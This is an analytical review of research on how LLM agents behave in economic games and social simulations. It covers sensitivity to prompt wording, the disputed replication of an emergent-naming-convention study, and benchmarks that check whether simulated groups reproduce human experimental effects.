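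For each description, they varied the sums of money and recorded the model's choices. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the choice from the sums, using several descriptions together, and applied it to a description they had left out. For comparison, they fitted a second regression to the left-out description itself. They measured the mismatch by total variation distance. If *P* and *Q* are the joint distributions of predictions and actual choices under the two regressions, the distance is

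TV = ½ Σ |*P* − *Q*|

summed over all combinations of prediction and choice. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The average across four models was 0.349, and individual models ranged from 0.308 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.437 for Gemma-3-12B. The differences between games were much larger. Wording mattered most in the games that researchers use to study cooperation and fairness. The average was 0.464 in the public goods game and 0.525 in both the trust game and the dictator game, in which one player decides how to share a sum, but only 0.052 for choices between lotteries.

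Dong and colleagues call these losses substantial, but they look small on another of their measures. On average, the transferred regression's typical prediction error was only about 1 per cent larger when models reasoned step by step, and 3 per cent larger when they answered directly. Total variation can be large even when predictions barely differ, because the researchers sort predictions into up to 20 bins, and a small shift can move many of them into the next bin. Two regressions fitted to different samples from the same description would not match exactly either, so the distance of 0.349 includes some estimation noise. It is therefore weaker evidence that the rules differ between descriptions than it first appears.

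It is also debatable whether a model should behave the same way under all 40 descriptions. Dong et al. argue that if the user cares only about the payoffs and there is a single best way to choose, a model that always chooses that way must ignore the story. But people may reasonably think that colleagues owe each other more than strangers do, so some of the variation in the social games could be a sensible response to context.

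Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but its effect varied by game and model. In the trust game, it made Llama-3.1-70B's behaviour more consistent across descriptions and Llama-3.1-8B's less consistent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well in the three games where the researchers tested it. The other models' average distances were smallest in those same games, so DeepSeek-R1's results do not show that reasoning models are more consistent in social games.

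### Robust in one game, fragile in another

A model that is insensitive to wording in one test may still be sensitive to it in another. In one game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge the other player's claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on 59, 59 and 58 per cent of its low numbers with three descriptions of the game, while GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8 per cent with the original description and on 67 and 65 per cent with the other two. But Haiku's cooperation fell by 78 points when Ye and colleagues turned a paragraph into a list.

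The bluffing result also shows that wording can change a comparison between models. With the original description, Haiku bluffed seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini, but with the two new descriptions GPT-4o-mini bluffed at least as often as Haiku. There were only ten games per condition, and the descriptions differed in more than style. Only the original used the word "bluff", and only the new ones displayed the range of permitted claims each round. Because of an error in the analysis, the first version of the paper reported no bluffing with the new descriptions.

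Studies of other games have also found that the same change to a prompt can affect models differently. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a game by the same factor, which leaves the incentives unchanged. As the payoffs grew, cooperation rose in some of its five models and fell in others, and the size of the effect also depended on the language of the prompt. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of norms in a repeated public goods game, four models responded differently to changes in the system prompt, with no consistent pattern by model family.

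Some changes of wording have only limited effects. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five versions of its prompts, each rewritten by a different leading model. Decisions based on stated values remained highly stable across the versions, while answers to a questionnaire about values varied moderately. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) examined how well models reproduce human behaviour in experiments. Paraphrasing changed the scores by at most 13.3 percentage points, and in all four combinations of model and study it changed them less than changing the agent's design did.

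### Isn't every method sensitive to something?

Ye and colleagues argue that LLM experiments need their own procedures for dealing with sensitivity to wording, because there are countless ways to phrase a prompt and nobody can tell by reading two versions whether a model will respond to them alike. They propose a system of robustness audits. One could object that this holds LLM experiments to an unfair standard, since survey results also depend on how questions are phrased, and older computer simulations depend on their starting values. Ye and colleagues accept that all methods are sensitive to such choices, but reply that other fields have developed ways of dealing with the problem. Machine-learning researchers test models on data they were not trained on, and social scientists rerun an analysis under many defensible choices to see whether the conclusion holds.

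The reply is convincing, and their results add a stronger reason, which is that a check on one model cannot replace a check on another. LLM experiments can still be useful, because a team can test each wording on each model and limit its claim to the combinations where the result holds. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) takes this approach to the dictator game, testing neutral variations of the prompt on many recent models.

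A study can test more persona formats without using more runs. Ye and colleagues used 360 two-agent runs to test three formats on four models, with 30 runs per combination. With ten runs per combination, the same total would have covered nine formats. The margin of error on GPT-5.2's 75-point drop would have grown from about 13 to about 23 points, still small enough to detect the drop easily, but the study would have missed smaller effects such as DeepSeek's.

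## What happened when a well-known result on AI conventions was challenged and rebuilt?

In 2025 *Science Advances* published an experiment in which groups of LLM agents agreed on a shared name without a leader, and often settled on a name that individual agents had not preferred. Two critics objected that the models might just be reproducing earlier research they had memorized. The researchers replied, and in 2026 another team rebuilt the experiment with a newer model. Agreement on a shared name has since appeared in many other models. The finding about group preferences still needs a proper retest, because the rebuilt experiment changed the model, the wording and several settings at once.

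### How a group settles on a name

The naming game is a simple model of how conventions such as greetings and word meanings arise. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave it to groups of 24 agents. In each round, two agents are picked at random, and each chooses a single-letter name from a freshly shuffled list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. The prompt shows an agent its last five interactions and describes a two-player game, without mentioning a group. No agent earns points for group-wide agreement.

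A shared name can still emerge, for example if every agent picks the name that its recent partners have used most often. If M is slightly more common than Q, agents encounter it more often, so more of them adopt it, and it becomes more common still until every agent uses it.

All four models in the study reached this point when choosing among ten letters. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by round 15, while the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose any letter of the alphabet, but the researchers ran those tests only on Llama 3 70B. They also used only that model to test a narrative prompt, a bullet-point prompt and names made of random characters, so these tests support the result more for Llama 3 70B than for the other three.

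### A preference that appears only in groups

More surprisingly, when groups had just two names to choose from, Q and M, most settled on M, even though agents with an empty memory picked each name about half the time in every model.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly groups held to a name. They started each group in full agreement and added "committed" agents that always used the other name, to see how many it took to convert everyone else.

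| Model | Groups that settled on M (of 40) | Committed share needed to overturn M (%) | Committed share needed to overturn Q (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 42 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 67 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 21 | 21 |

(The Llama 3 70B groups in the test with committed agents had 48 members and shorter memories. The zero for Llama 3.1 means that its groups abandoned Q without any committed agents.)

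The paper describes a collective bias across all four models, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Its runs split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The strong evidence comes from three models, all made by Meta. The bias also depends on the names used. Llama 3 70B groups chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24, which is compatible with a coin toss.

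The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to how agents respond to their first few interactions. After one match, an agent repeated the name 99.4 per cent of the time, and after one mismatch it switched 97.3 per cent of the time, with no overall preference for either name. The bias appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. With the two names swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. As more agents chose M, others met it more often and the difference grew.

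"Individually unbiased" therefore means unbiased with an empty memory. The uneven response to mismatches is also a property of a single agent, and the researchers measured it by questioning agents one at a time. The group of agents creates the histories that trigger this response. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, examines how this depends on the number of agents.

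### Were the models remembering the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. One was that, after a match, the program trims an agent's list of names to the one that matched, which makes further matches more likely whatever the model does. The original researchers replied that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. A better answer is that the set-up published with the 2026 rebuilding has no such rule, and its groups still converged.

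The other objection was that the models' training data probably included descriptions of similar games. An agent that recognises the game and has learned how such games usually end may reproduce earlier findings rather than form a convention spontaneously. An observer can't tell which happened from its choices alone.

To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked three questions: whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting the final outcome, even though the question implied that the game would converge.

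The critics write that the models used in the original paper also recognised the game, but only one of those exact models, Llama 3 70B, is on their list. The list has a later snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and leaves out Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Recognising the game when asked about it also doesn't show that a model uses that knowledge when it plays.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, added their own question, asking eight models five times each whether the game involved a single opponent or a whole population. The models always answered that it was a single opponent. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the models were not drawing on earlier naming-game research, most of which involves large groups. The evidence is weaker than that, because the prompt says that Player 1 is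 playing Player 2 for 100 rounds, and any careful reader would give the same answer.

Their argument about the best move is stronger. If every agent kept the first name that worked, different pairs would lock in different names and the group would never agree. Switching after a mismatch isn't enough either, because if both agents in a mismatched pair adopt each other's name, the number of agents using each name stays the same. To reach agreement, agents have to respond to a longer history than the textbook advice requires. A model could have learned to do that in training too, but that would be a more general skill than remembering one rule.

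Recall also does not easily explain the other results. The models could not have learned from any earlier study that groups prefer M to Q. Agents following a remembered script towards agreement should not abandon an established name, as Llama 3.1 agents did, or give in to a committed minority. Training could still explain the preference without recall of a study, since models may learn to favour certain letters. When Llama 3 70B agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which individual agents also overwhelmingly favoured.

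Barrie and Törnberg therefore show that recall could explain why groups agree, but they don't show that it does. The reply makes a good case that recall doesn't explain which name wins or how easily a minority can replace it.

### Testing the recall explanation

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because a model could still recognise its structure. They suggest inventing a completely new game. Another approach is to change a familiar game so that remembering it leads to the wrong choice.

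In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf did this with twelve open-weight models. He also asked each model separately whether it recognised the games, and recognition did not predict behaviour in any of them. He ran a version of the naming game that rewards agents for choosing different names, and reports that this did not reverse the formation of conventions, which he counts as a sign of robustness. But if agents went on matching when matching lost them points, they were ignoring the incentive, as one would expect if they were following a remembered script or a fixed habit.

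His experiment also shows that an irrelevant detail can look like recall. Six models agreed on a name within 50 interactions, the earliest point his test could detect. In the five whose records he kept, all of the first 20 interactions were matches on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the models were retrieving a known outcome. Then he noticed that every agent had seen the ten names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own order, the five models still agreed, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list from the start, so this fault doesn't affect their result.

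Two models formed no convention in Bin Tareaf's standard set-up. One was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from the same family as one that had always formed a convention in the original study. When he gave its agents a self-interested persona, they formed a convention in every run. Whether the result replicates can therefore depend on the prompt.

How much recall matters depends on whether the claim is about AI systems or people. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat LLMs as substitutes for human participants. If AI agents coordinate well because their training data covered coordination, they will have that knowledge wherever businesses use them, so the observation that they agree still stands. Recall would be much more damaging to a claim about people, because a model that matches human results may simply be reproducing them from its training data.

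The models don't match people very well on how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. In human experiments, the threshold is between 21 and 25 per cent of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate it for seven models, and none fell in that range. In the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was 21 per cent, but the Llama models' thresholds ranged from 0 to 67 per cent.

### Rebuilding the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6

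In 2026, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the two-name game to test how much the outcome depends on details that a reader of the original paper might get wrong. The test was part of their case for a standard way of documenting such studies. They kept the 24 agents, the five-interaction memory and the payoffs, but used Claude Sonnet 4.6. They made a baseline from their best reading of the main text, plus seven variants that each changed one detail, and ran each of the eight versions 20 times.

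| Version | Groups that settled on M (of 20) | Share | 95% confidence interval | Rounds to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 0.35 | 0.18–0.57 | 16.1 |
| History written as a narrative | 9 | 0.45 | 0.26–0.66 | 15.6 |
| History in JSON, a data format | 6 | 0.30 | 0.15–0.52 | 17.6 |
| Oldest interaction listed first | 9 | 0.45 | 0.26–0.66 | 19.9 |
| Score counted over the whole game | 7 | 0.35 | 0.18–0.57 | 14.9 |
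| Everyone paired once per round | 11 | 0.55 | 0.34–0.74 | 19.4 |
| Random name after one unreadable reply | 7 | 0.35 | 0.18–0.57 | 15.3 |
| Model addressed as the player | 20 | 1.00 | 0.84–1.00 | 5.3 |

(The last column gives the first round in which at least 95 per cent of interactions matched, averaged over runs. The paper's estimate of about 200 model calls per run must be too low, because that would give each of the 24 agents only about eight turns.)

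Every version of the prompt except the last is in the third person, telling the model that it is observing a game and asking it to predict Player 1's next choice. The last version says "You are playing a coordination game with another player". Downes and colleagues call this first-person framing, though grammatically it is the second person. This change made every group settle on M and reach agreement about three times as fast as in the baseline.

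### Why seven of the results are compatible with a coin toss

If a group had no preference, each run would be like tossing a fair coin to choose between M and Q. Twenty tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the baseline's 7 to 13 about 26 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 6 to 14 split with the JSON history about 12 per cent of the time. Each third-person version has a confidence interval that includes 0.5, so none of them shows a group preference on its own.

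But these results don't rule out a preference, since the baseline's interval includes true shares of M from 18 to 57 per cent. They also don't prove that the six third-person variants behave like the baseline. With 20 runs per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 44 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a sizeable effect from changing the format of the history.

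Taken together, the third-person versions may even favour Q. M won 56 of their 140 runs (40 per cent), and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 2 per cent of the time. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it combines seven different designs that all used the same 20 random seeds (starting values for the program's random choices).

The difference between the baseline and the version that addresses the model as a player is far too large to be chance (*p* ≈ 0.00001). Both used the same model and settings, so the wording must have caused it.

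It is harder to explain why the wording had this effect. Downes and colleagues also questioned single agents about made-up histories, 300 times per history. With an empty memory, the model chose M 58.7 per cent of the time as a player and 68 per cent as an observer. In theory, even a small individual preference can decide what a group settles on. That could explain why the players always ended up with M, but not why the observers, who had a stronger preference for M, did not. When the history contained two mismatches, single agents leaned towards Q as players and M as observers, the opposite of what the groups tended to choose.

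### Neither a successful nor a failed replication

The rebuilding affects the original study's two claims differently. Groups agreed on a name in all eight versions, so this result extends to a model released long after the original four.

Testing the claim about collective bias requires agents with no individual preference, but Sonnet 4.6 preferred M before it had any history. The rebuilt experiment therefore couldn't show whether a bias emerges from unbiased agents. In their tests with random characters, Flint Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing new pairs of names until they found a pair whose two names the model chose about equally often. Downes and colleagues could have done the same for Sonnet 4.6.

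Several settings changed along with the model. The original used a temperature of 0.5, and the rebuilding used 0.7. This could matter, because temperature affects models differently. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, tested three small models in another version of the game. A higher temperature slowed agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, made little difference to Mistral 7B and sped up agreement in Phi-3 14B. (Their abstract says that groups always agreed, but at the lowest temperature the Phi-3 groups still hadn't done so after 175,000 interactions.)

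The original agents also had almost no room to reason. Their prompt asked for the answer first and the reason afterwards, and the researchers cut replies off after six tokens, barely enough for the answer. The rebuilt version allowed 1,024 tokens, so Sonnet 4.6 could reason at length before choosing.

The wording of the question changed too. Downes and colleagues followed the original paper's description of the agent as an outside observer who forecasts the next move. But in the prompt printed in the supplement, the original agents were asked which action Player 1 *should* pick. That is a request for advice, and the best advice may differ from the most likely move. The baseline is a reasonable reading of the paper's text, but neither it nor any of the other versions, eight in all, tested the original question.

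Sonnet 4.6 groups may have a preference that 20 runs were too few to establish. If they have none, the reason could be the model, the temperature, the room for reasoning or the question. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows how sensitive their own version is, not a property of the original system.

### Three kinds of replication

Researchers can repeat an LLM experiment in at least three ways, which answer different questions.

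| Kind | What stays the same | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replication | Model snapshot, prompts, settings and code | The original result was due to chance or an error, or something has changed behind the model's name |
| Replication with a new model | Prompts, settings and code | The result does not extend to the new model, or the original was wrong |
| Reconstruction from the text | The written description, and ideally the model | The description leaves out or obscures something that matters |

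The rebuild used a new model and also reconstructed the experiment from the paper's description, so it can't separate the causes in the last two rows. Running the reconstruction on Llama 3 70B would have shown whether the description is sufficient to reproduce the result, and running the original code on Sonnet 4.6 would have shown whether the finding extends to that model.

Other studies depart further from the original and are better described as extensions. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) used the same payoffs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten letters and a prompt that addresses the model as a player, but placed 16 agents in fixed networks where each could meet only three neighbours. In networks of tightly connected clusters, groups often stopped changing while several names were still in use. Since all the networks used the same model, the comparison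 shows that the pattern of contacts affects whether Gemini agents agree. This doesn't contradict the original finding, which concerned agents that could meet anyone.

The main result can still be replicated directly because Flint Ashery and colleagues published their code and three of their four models have open weights. Llama 3 70B would be a good first model to test. Its groups chose M in all 40 runs, so even 20 new runs would be enough to reveal a large discrepancy. A team could then run the same code on newer models, using a pair of names that each model chooses equally often at first. Weaker preferences would take more runs to detect, with about 85 per model needed to reliably distinguish a 65 per cent preference, the rate observed in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from an even split.

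## How often do simulated human social effects replicate, and does the model matter?

LLMs that simulate one person at a time reproduce many of the simple effects found in human experiments, but they do worse when simulating interacting groups. In a test of eight models on 30 classic social experiments, the choice of model made little difference to how many effects came out in the right direction. The choice of experiment mattered far more, and rewording one instruction changed that number more than switching models did.

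### One participant at a time

Most experiments on people compare two conditions, and the treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between them. To simulate an experiment, researchers show an LLM the materials that people saw in each condition, often with a different persona for each simulated participant, and calculate the effect in the same way.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, defend this use of LLMs. Their strongest evidence is a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 experiments on representative US samples. By their account, GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in treatment effects, after a correction for measurement error. They also cite an interview-based simulation of 1,052 real people, which predicted their survey answers 85 per cent as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

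Anthis and colleagues acknowledge five problems. LLM answers vary too little, misrepresent some groups and lean towards pleasing the user. LLMs may also match human behaviour through very different mechanisms, and may fail in situations unlike those researchers have studied. In one game, players request between 11 and 20 points and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one point less than their opponent. LLMs almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. Anthis and colleagues consider all five problems solvable, since most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies. For now, they recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory work, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

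In two sets of replications, simulated participants reproduced main effects more often than interaction effects, in which the influence of one factor depends on another. Cui and colleagues repeated dozens of psychological experiments with GPT-4, which reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects and 46 to 63 per cent of the interaction effects, according to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026). *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) found a wider gap in media research. Its simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76 per cent) and 6 of 22 interaction effects (27 per cent). Interaction effects also replicate less often with human participants, partly because they need larger samples.

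Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, report much lower rates from a pilot. They compared LLM results with Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments on new participants. The results agreed in 37.5 per cent of studies when the models had personas and in 7.7 per cent when they did not. Those percentages fit 6 of 16 studies and 1 of 13, so the benefit of personas could be due to chance. Many Labs 2 had confirmed only 52.9 per cent of the original findings that Wong and Maier selected, so a simulation may reproduce a published effect that people don't show.

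The model matters for this kind of simulation. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 models that shared an architecture and a body of training text but differed up to a hundredfold in the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power were better at predicting people's survey answers, their choices in psychology experiments and their later answers in a long-running survey. Computing power explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in each case. But it did not improve every result. For example, it did not bring the models closer to human risk aversion. The researchers did not test interacting agents.

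*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) ran 11 models through laboratory experiments on operations management, the study of how firms run supply chains and services, including some experiments in which people interact. Newer and larger models were more likely to replicate the experiments, but nearly every model failed on at least one. The easier experiments had a single decision maker, while those that even the strongest models found difficult had several people interacting.

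### Five group experiments, redesigned

Group simulations can also fail because of their design, whichever model runs them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited 42 simulations of collective human behaviour against six requirements, whose initials form the name:

- **Profile:** agents differ in background or personality.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to each other, and not to statistics that the researcher supplies.
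- **Memory:** agents retain and update what they have learned.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt doesn't tell agents to show the behaviour under study.
- **Unawareness:** the model can't recognise the experiment.
- **Realism:** researchers check the results against data on real people, and not only against a theory.

Zhou and colleagues could assess 34 of the 42 studies, and three of those met every requirement. The other 31, or 91.2 per cent, violated at least one. The paper gives 90.7 per cent, which doesn't correspond to any whole number of studies out of 34 or 42, but the difference is too small to matter. The standard is strict, because a single violation is enough for a study to count towards the figure. GovSim, the fishing simulation by Piatti and colleagues, violates two requirements because its agents have no individual profiles and models recognise the experiment.

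Another headline figure, that 65.3 per cent of prompts exert too much control, is less reliable. It comes from five LLM judges, which Zhou and colleagues found often misclassified ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

They then reran five of the experiments, first in the original form and then with a design that followed their principles.

| Experiment | Model | Change to the design | Result |
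|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | GPT-3.5 | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents believing the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent |
| Friends and enemies among three agents | Llama 3 70B | Gave agents personalities and let them infer relationships from conversation | Balanced groups fell from 61 to 34 per cent |
| Telephone game | GPT-3.5 | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Messages drifted from the original faster |
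| Following the majority | GPT-4o-mini | Replaced a count of other agents' answers with a discussion | Agents changed their answers less, and in some settings the effect vanished |
| Growth of a friendship network | not named | Replaced friend counts with impressions from conversation | The network came closer to Twitter data |

The abstract's claim that the reported effects "often vanish or reverse" is too strong for these results. Three effects became weaker, and one of those disappeared in some settings. The friendship network became more realistic. In the telephone game, messages became less accurate, so the distortion the game is known for became stronger. Yet the paper's introduction lists this distortion among the effects that vanish or reverse.

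In the clearest example, the fake news simulation, the original prompt told agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs, so the result could not show that they would do so on their own. The drop also persisted when Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts.

The experiment on friends and enemies is harder to interpret. A group of three is balanced if all are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all are enemies. The runs started from each of the 64 possible combinations of one-way likes and dislikes. If a relationship counts only when the feeling is mutual, five of those combinations (8 per cent) are balanced, so 34 per cent would still be a considerable move towards balance. The redesign also changed the measurement, because the original agents stated each relationship as a label, while the new ones described it in words, which a sentiment program then classified.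 Errors by that program could make a balanced group look unbalanced.

The test of majority influence has a similar problem, because a discussion is a weaker and less precise signal than a statement that ten others chose B. Agents might follow the majority less for that reason alone, even if the original effect was real.

### A faulty design can replicate on every model

In the four experiments where Zhou and colleagues name the model, each rerun changed the design but used only one model, so the changes they found are evidence about the instructions and the flow of information. The models were also older, so the reruns can't show whether a model from 2026 would behave the same way.

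The two causes of failure need different checks. A team can rerun the same design on other models to see whether the result depends on the model, then change the design on one model to see whether the design produced the result. A result that replicates across models still needs the second check. If a prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias, most capable models will probably comply, and the result could replicate on all of them without revealing anything about people.

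A result that comes from the prompt may be common to many models, so Zhou and colleagues' advice to describe the results of flawed simulations as "model-specific behaviors" is only partly right. They are right that such a result isn't evidence of a universal social law. They also limit their principles to claims about people. A researcher who wants to know how identical AI agents behave has no reason to give them different personalities.

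Comparing simulations with human data would expose many of these problems, but researchers often make only weak comparisons. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 multi-agent simulations of human behaviour in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025). (Törnberg is also one of the critics of the naming game experiment.) They asked whether each study had shown operational validity, meaning that its output was accurate enough for its intended purpose. About half of the studies used some external, objective check. Subjective judgements, such as whether a conversation seemed believable, were the main method in 22 studies, including 15 that relied on them entirely.

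An objective check can also test the wrong behaviour. In a study of how an algorithm changes what people share, showing that the agents write like humans does little to support the conclusions. Larooij and Törnberg recommend checking the behaviour that the simulation is supposed to explain, in this case sharing. They searched for papers in March 2025 and one person classified them, so the counts describe the field's early years and involve some judgement.

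Most of the studies they reviewed also relied on a single run, which they attribute partly to cost. They estimate that one run with 100 agents would cost $5 on GPT-4.1 nano and $100 on GPT-4.1. Varying two settings, with ten values each and ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 on GPT-4.1 nano and $100,000 on GPT-4.1, although they give the GPT-4.1 total as half a million dollars.

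### Thirty classic experiments

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests group simulations more systematically. Its benchmark, REFLEX, turns 30 human studies into simulations, most with between 4 and 12 agents. Each simulation compares conditions that differ in one social factor, such as whether players can punish each other or whether buyers can see a seller's record. The agents see only what a participant in their position would see, and a program works out the consequences of their actions. The researchers then check whether the treatment effect has the same direction as in the original study.

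They ran each of the 30 experiments on eight models, with five different samples of simulated participants (seeds) per model, giving 1,200 results. Separately, they described each experiment to the same models and asked them to predict the direction of the effect.

The main measure is the net directional score:

score = share of results in the right direction − share of results in the reverse direction

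A result with no difference between the conditions counts as neither right nor reversed. The score is 1 if every effect has the right direction, −1 if every effect is reversed, and about 0 if the directions are random. The last column below shows how many of the 30 experiments fell into each category, averaged over the five seeds.

| Model | Score when predicting | Score when acting | Acting: right / no effect / reversed |
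|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.847 | 0.453 | 19.8 / 4.0 / 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.800 | 0.293 | 17.6 / 3.6 / 8.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.753 | 0.287 | 17.4 / 3.8 / 8.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.713 | 0.200 | 16.4 / 3.2 / 10.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.707 | 0.260 | 16.6 / 4.6 / 8.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.680 | 0.307 | 18.2 / 2.8 / 9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.647 | 0.260 | 15.8 / 6.2 / 8.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.533 | 0.140 | 14.8 / 4.6 / 10.6 |

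All eight models predicted the effects better than they acted them out, and each difference was statistically significant. Even GLM-5.3, which did best at both, reversed about six effects in 30 when it acted them out. Giving its agents the model's own prediction raised the score only to 0.520, an increase that could be due to chance.

The experiments could be reproduced. Zheng and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 full details of how each simulation worked and had it write fixed rules for the agents. Agents that followed these rules scored 0.853.

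The results weaken the case for using group simulations even in exploratory work. When GLM-5.3's groups showed any effect, it was in the right direction 76 per cent of the time. When the model predicted an effect without running a simulation, it was right 93 per cent of the time and used far less compute. However, these are well-known studies and the models may have memorised some of the results, so the advantage of prediction could be smaller for a new experiment.

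REFLEX counts even a tiny difference as an effect, so when a factor has almost no influence on the agents, chance decides whether the result is scored as right or reversed. REFLEX also takes each correct answer from a single classic study, which might not itself replicate.

### Why matching individuals is not enough

A model can reproduce how often each person chooses each action and still get the direction of the group effect wrong. Zheng and colleagues prove this with an example in which two players each choose 0 or 1 in two rounds and succeed if their second choices match.

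In round one, both players choose at random. In round two, the first player always repeats their earlier choice. In the control condition, the second player can't see that choice and also repeats their own, so the pair succeeds half the time. In the treatment condition, the second player sees the first player's choice before round two. Suppose humans copy it and models do the opposite. Human pairs then always succeed, so showing the choice raises their success rate by 50 percentage points. Model pairs always fail, so it lowers theirs by 50 points.

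Yet each player, human or model, chooses 1 exactly half the time in every round and condition, so comparing only these frequencies would show a perfect match. The difference is in how the second player responds to the first.

The proof shows that such a reversal is possible, but not that it explains the low scores. It suggests a better check, which is to compare how people and models respond to the same action by a partner. Affonso's rates of cooperation after a partner cooperates or defects are one such measure.

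Zheng and colleagues argue that small mismatches accumulate as agents react to each other. To test this, they graded each experiment from 1 to 4 by the number of steps between the social factor and the outcome. Averaging their results for each experiment gives scores of about 0.54, 0.34, 0.29 and 0.08 for the four levels. The trend supports their explanation, but scores at the same level can differ greatly, with one level 4 experiment scoring 1.00 and another −0.65. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the grades involve judgement.

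### How much did the model matter?

To compare the influence of the model with that of the experiment, Zheng and colleagues used a measure called partial eta squared:

η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

For whether a result had the right direction, it was 0.353 for the experiment and 0.015 for the model. The gap is partly due to there being 30 experiments and only eight models. But the *F* statistics, which adjust for the number of categories, also differed widely, at 21.2 and 2.4. The model's influence was small but statistically significant.

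This is good evidence that switching among these eight models would not have changed the overall conclusion, since none of them simulated groups reliably. Some individual results were also the same for every model. Three experiments reproduced the human result in all 40 runs. In another, players had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours'. Long-range links should have helped, but all eight models did worse with them on average.

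The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Zheng and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 five paraphrases of the instruction that sets the agents' role, and its score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the eight models. With the least favourable paraphrase, GLM-5.3 would have fallen from first place to sixth. Other models might respond differently to the same paraphrases, as with the persona formats that Ye and colleagues tested.

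The analysis estimates how much scores vary by model and by experiment, but not whether different models succeed at different experiments. Two models could each get 18 effects right and have only nine of them in common. In a simulated music market, showing how popular each song was had the right effect in 20 of the 40 runs and the reverse effect in the other 20. Either the models disagreed with each other, or each was inconsistent across runs. A researcher who cares about one particular effect therefore can't assume that all eight models would give the same answer.

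Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, also found failures that many models shared. They surveyed agents about a topic, paired them for a conversation and had another LLM rate how much they agreed. Five of nine models passed a simple test, in which agents with similar views should agree more. None passed a stricter test, in which two agents who both dislike something should agree as much as two who both like it. With Gemma-3-12B, agreement averaged 2.6 out of 5 for shared dislike and 4.8 for shared liking. But all nine models had at most 12 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

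### The direction of an effect and the level of a behaviour

These results are compatible with the large gaps in cooperation between models, such as Affonso's range from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, because REFLEX measures the direction of a change and Affonso measures the level of a behaviour. Suppose people contribute 40 per cent of their money without punishment and 60 per cent with it. One model might go from 80 to 85 per cent and another from 5 to 50. Both changes are in the right direction and would count equally in REFLEX, although the models' contributions without punishment are 75 points apart and the effect is 5 points in one and 45 in the other.

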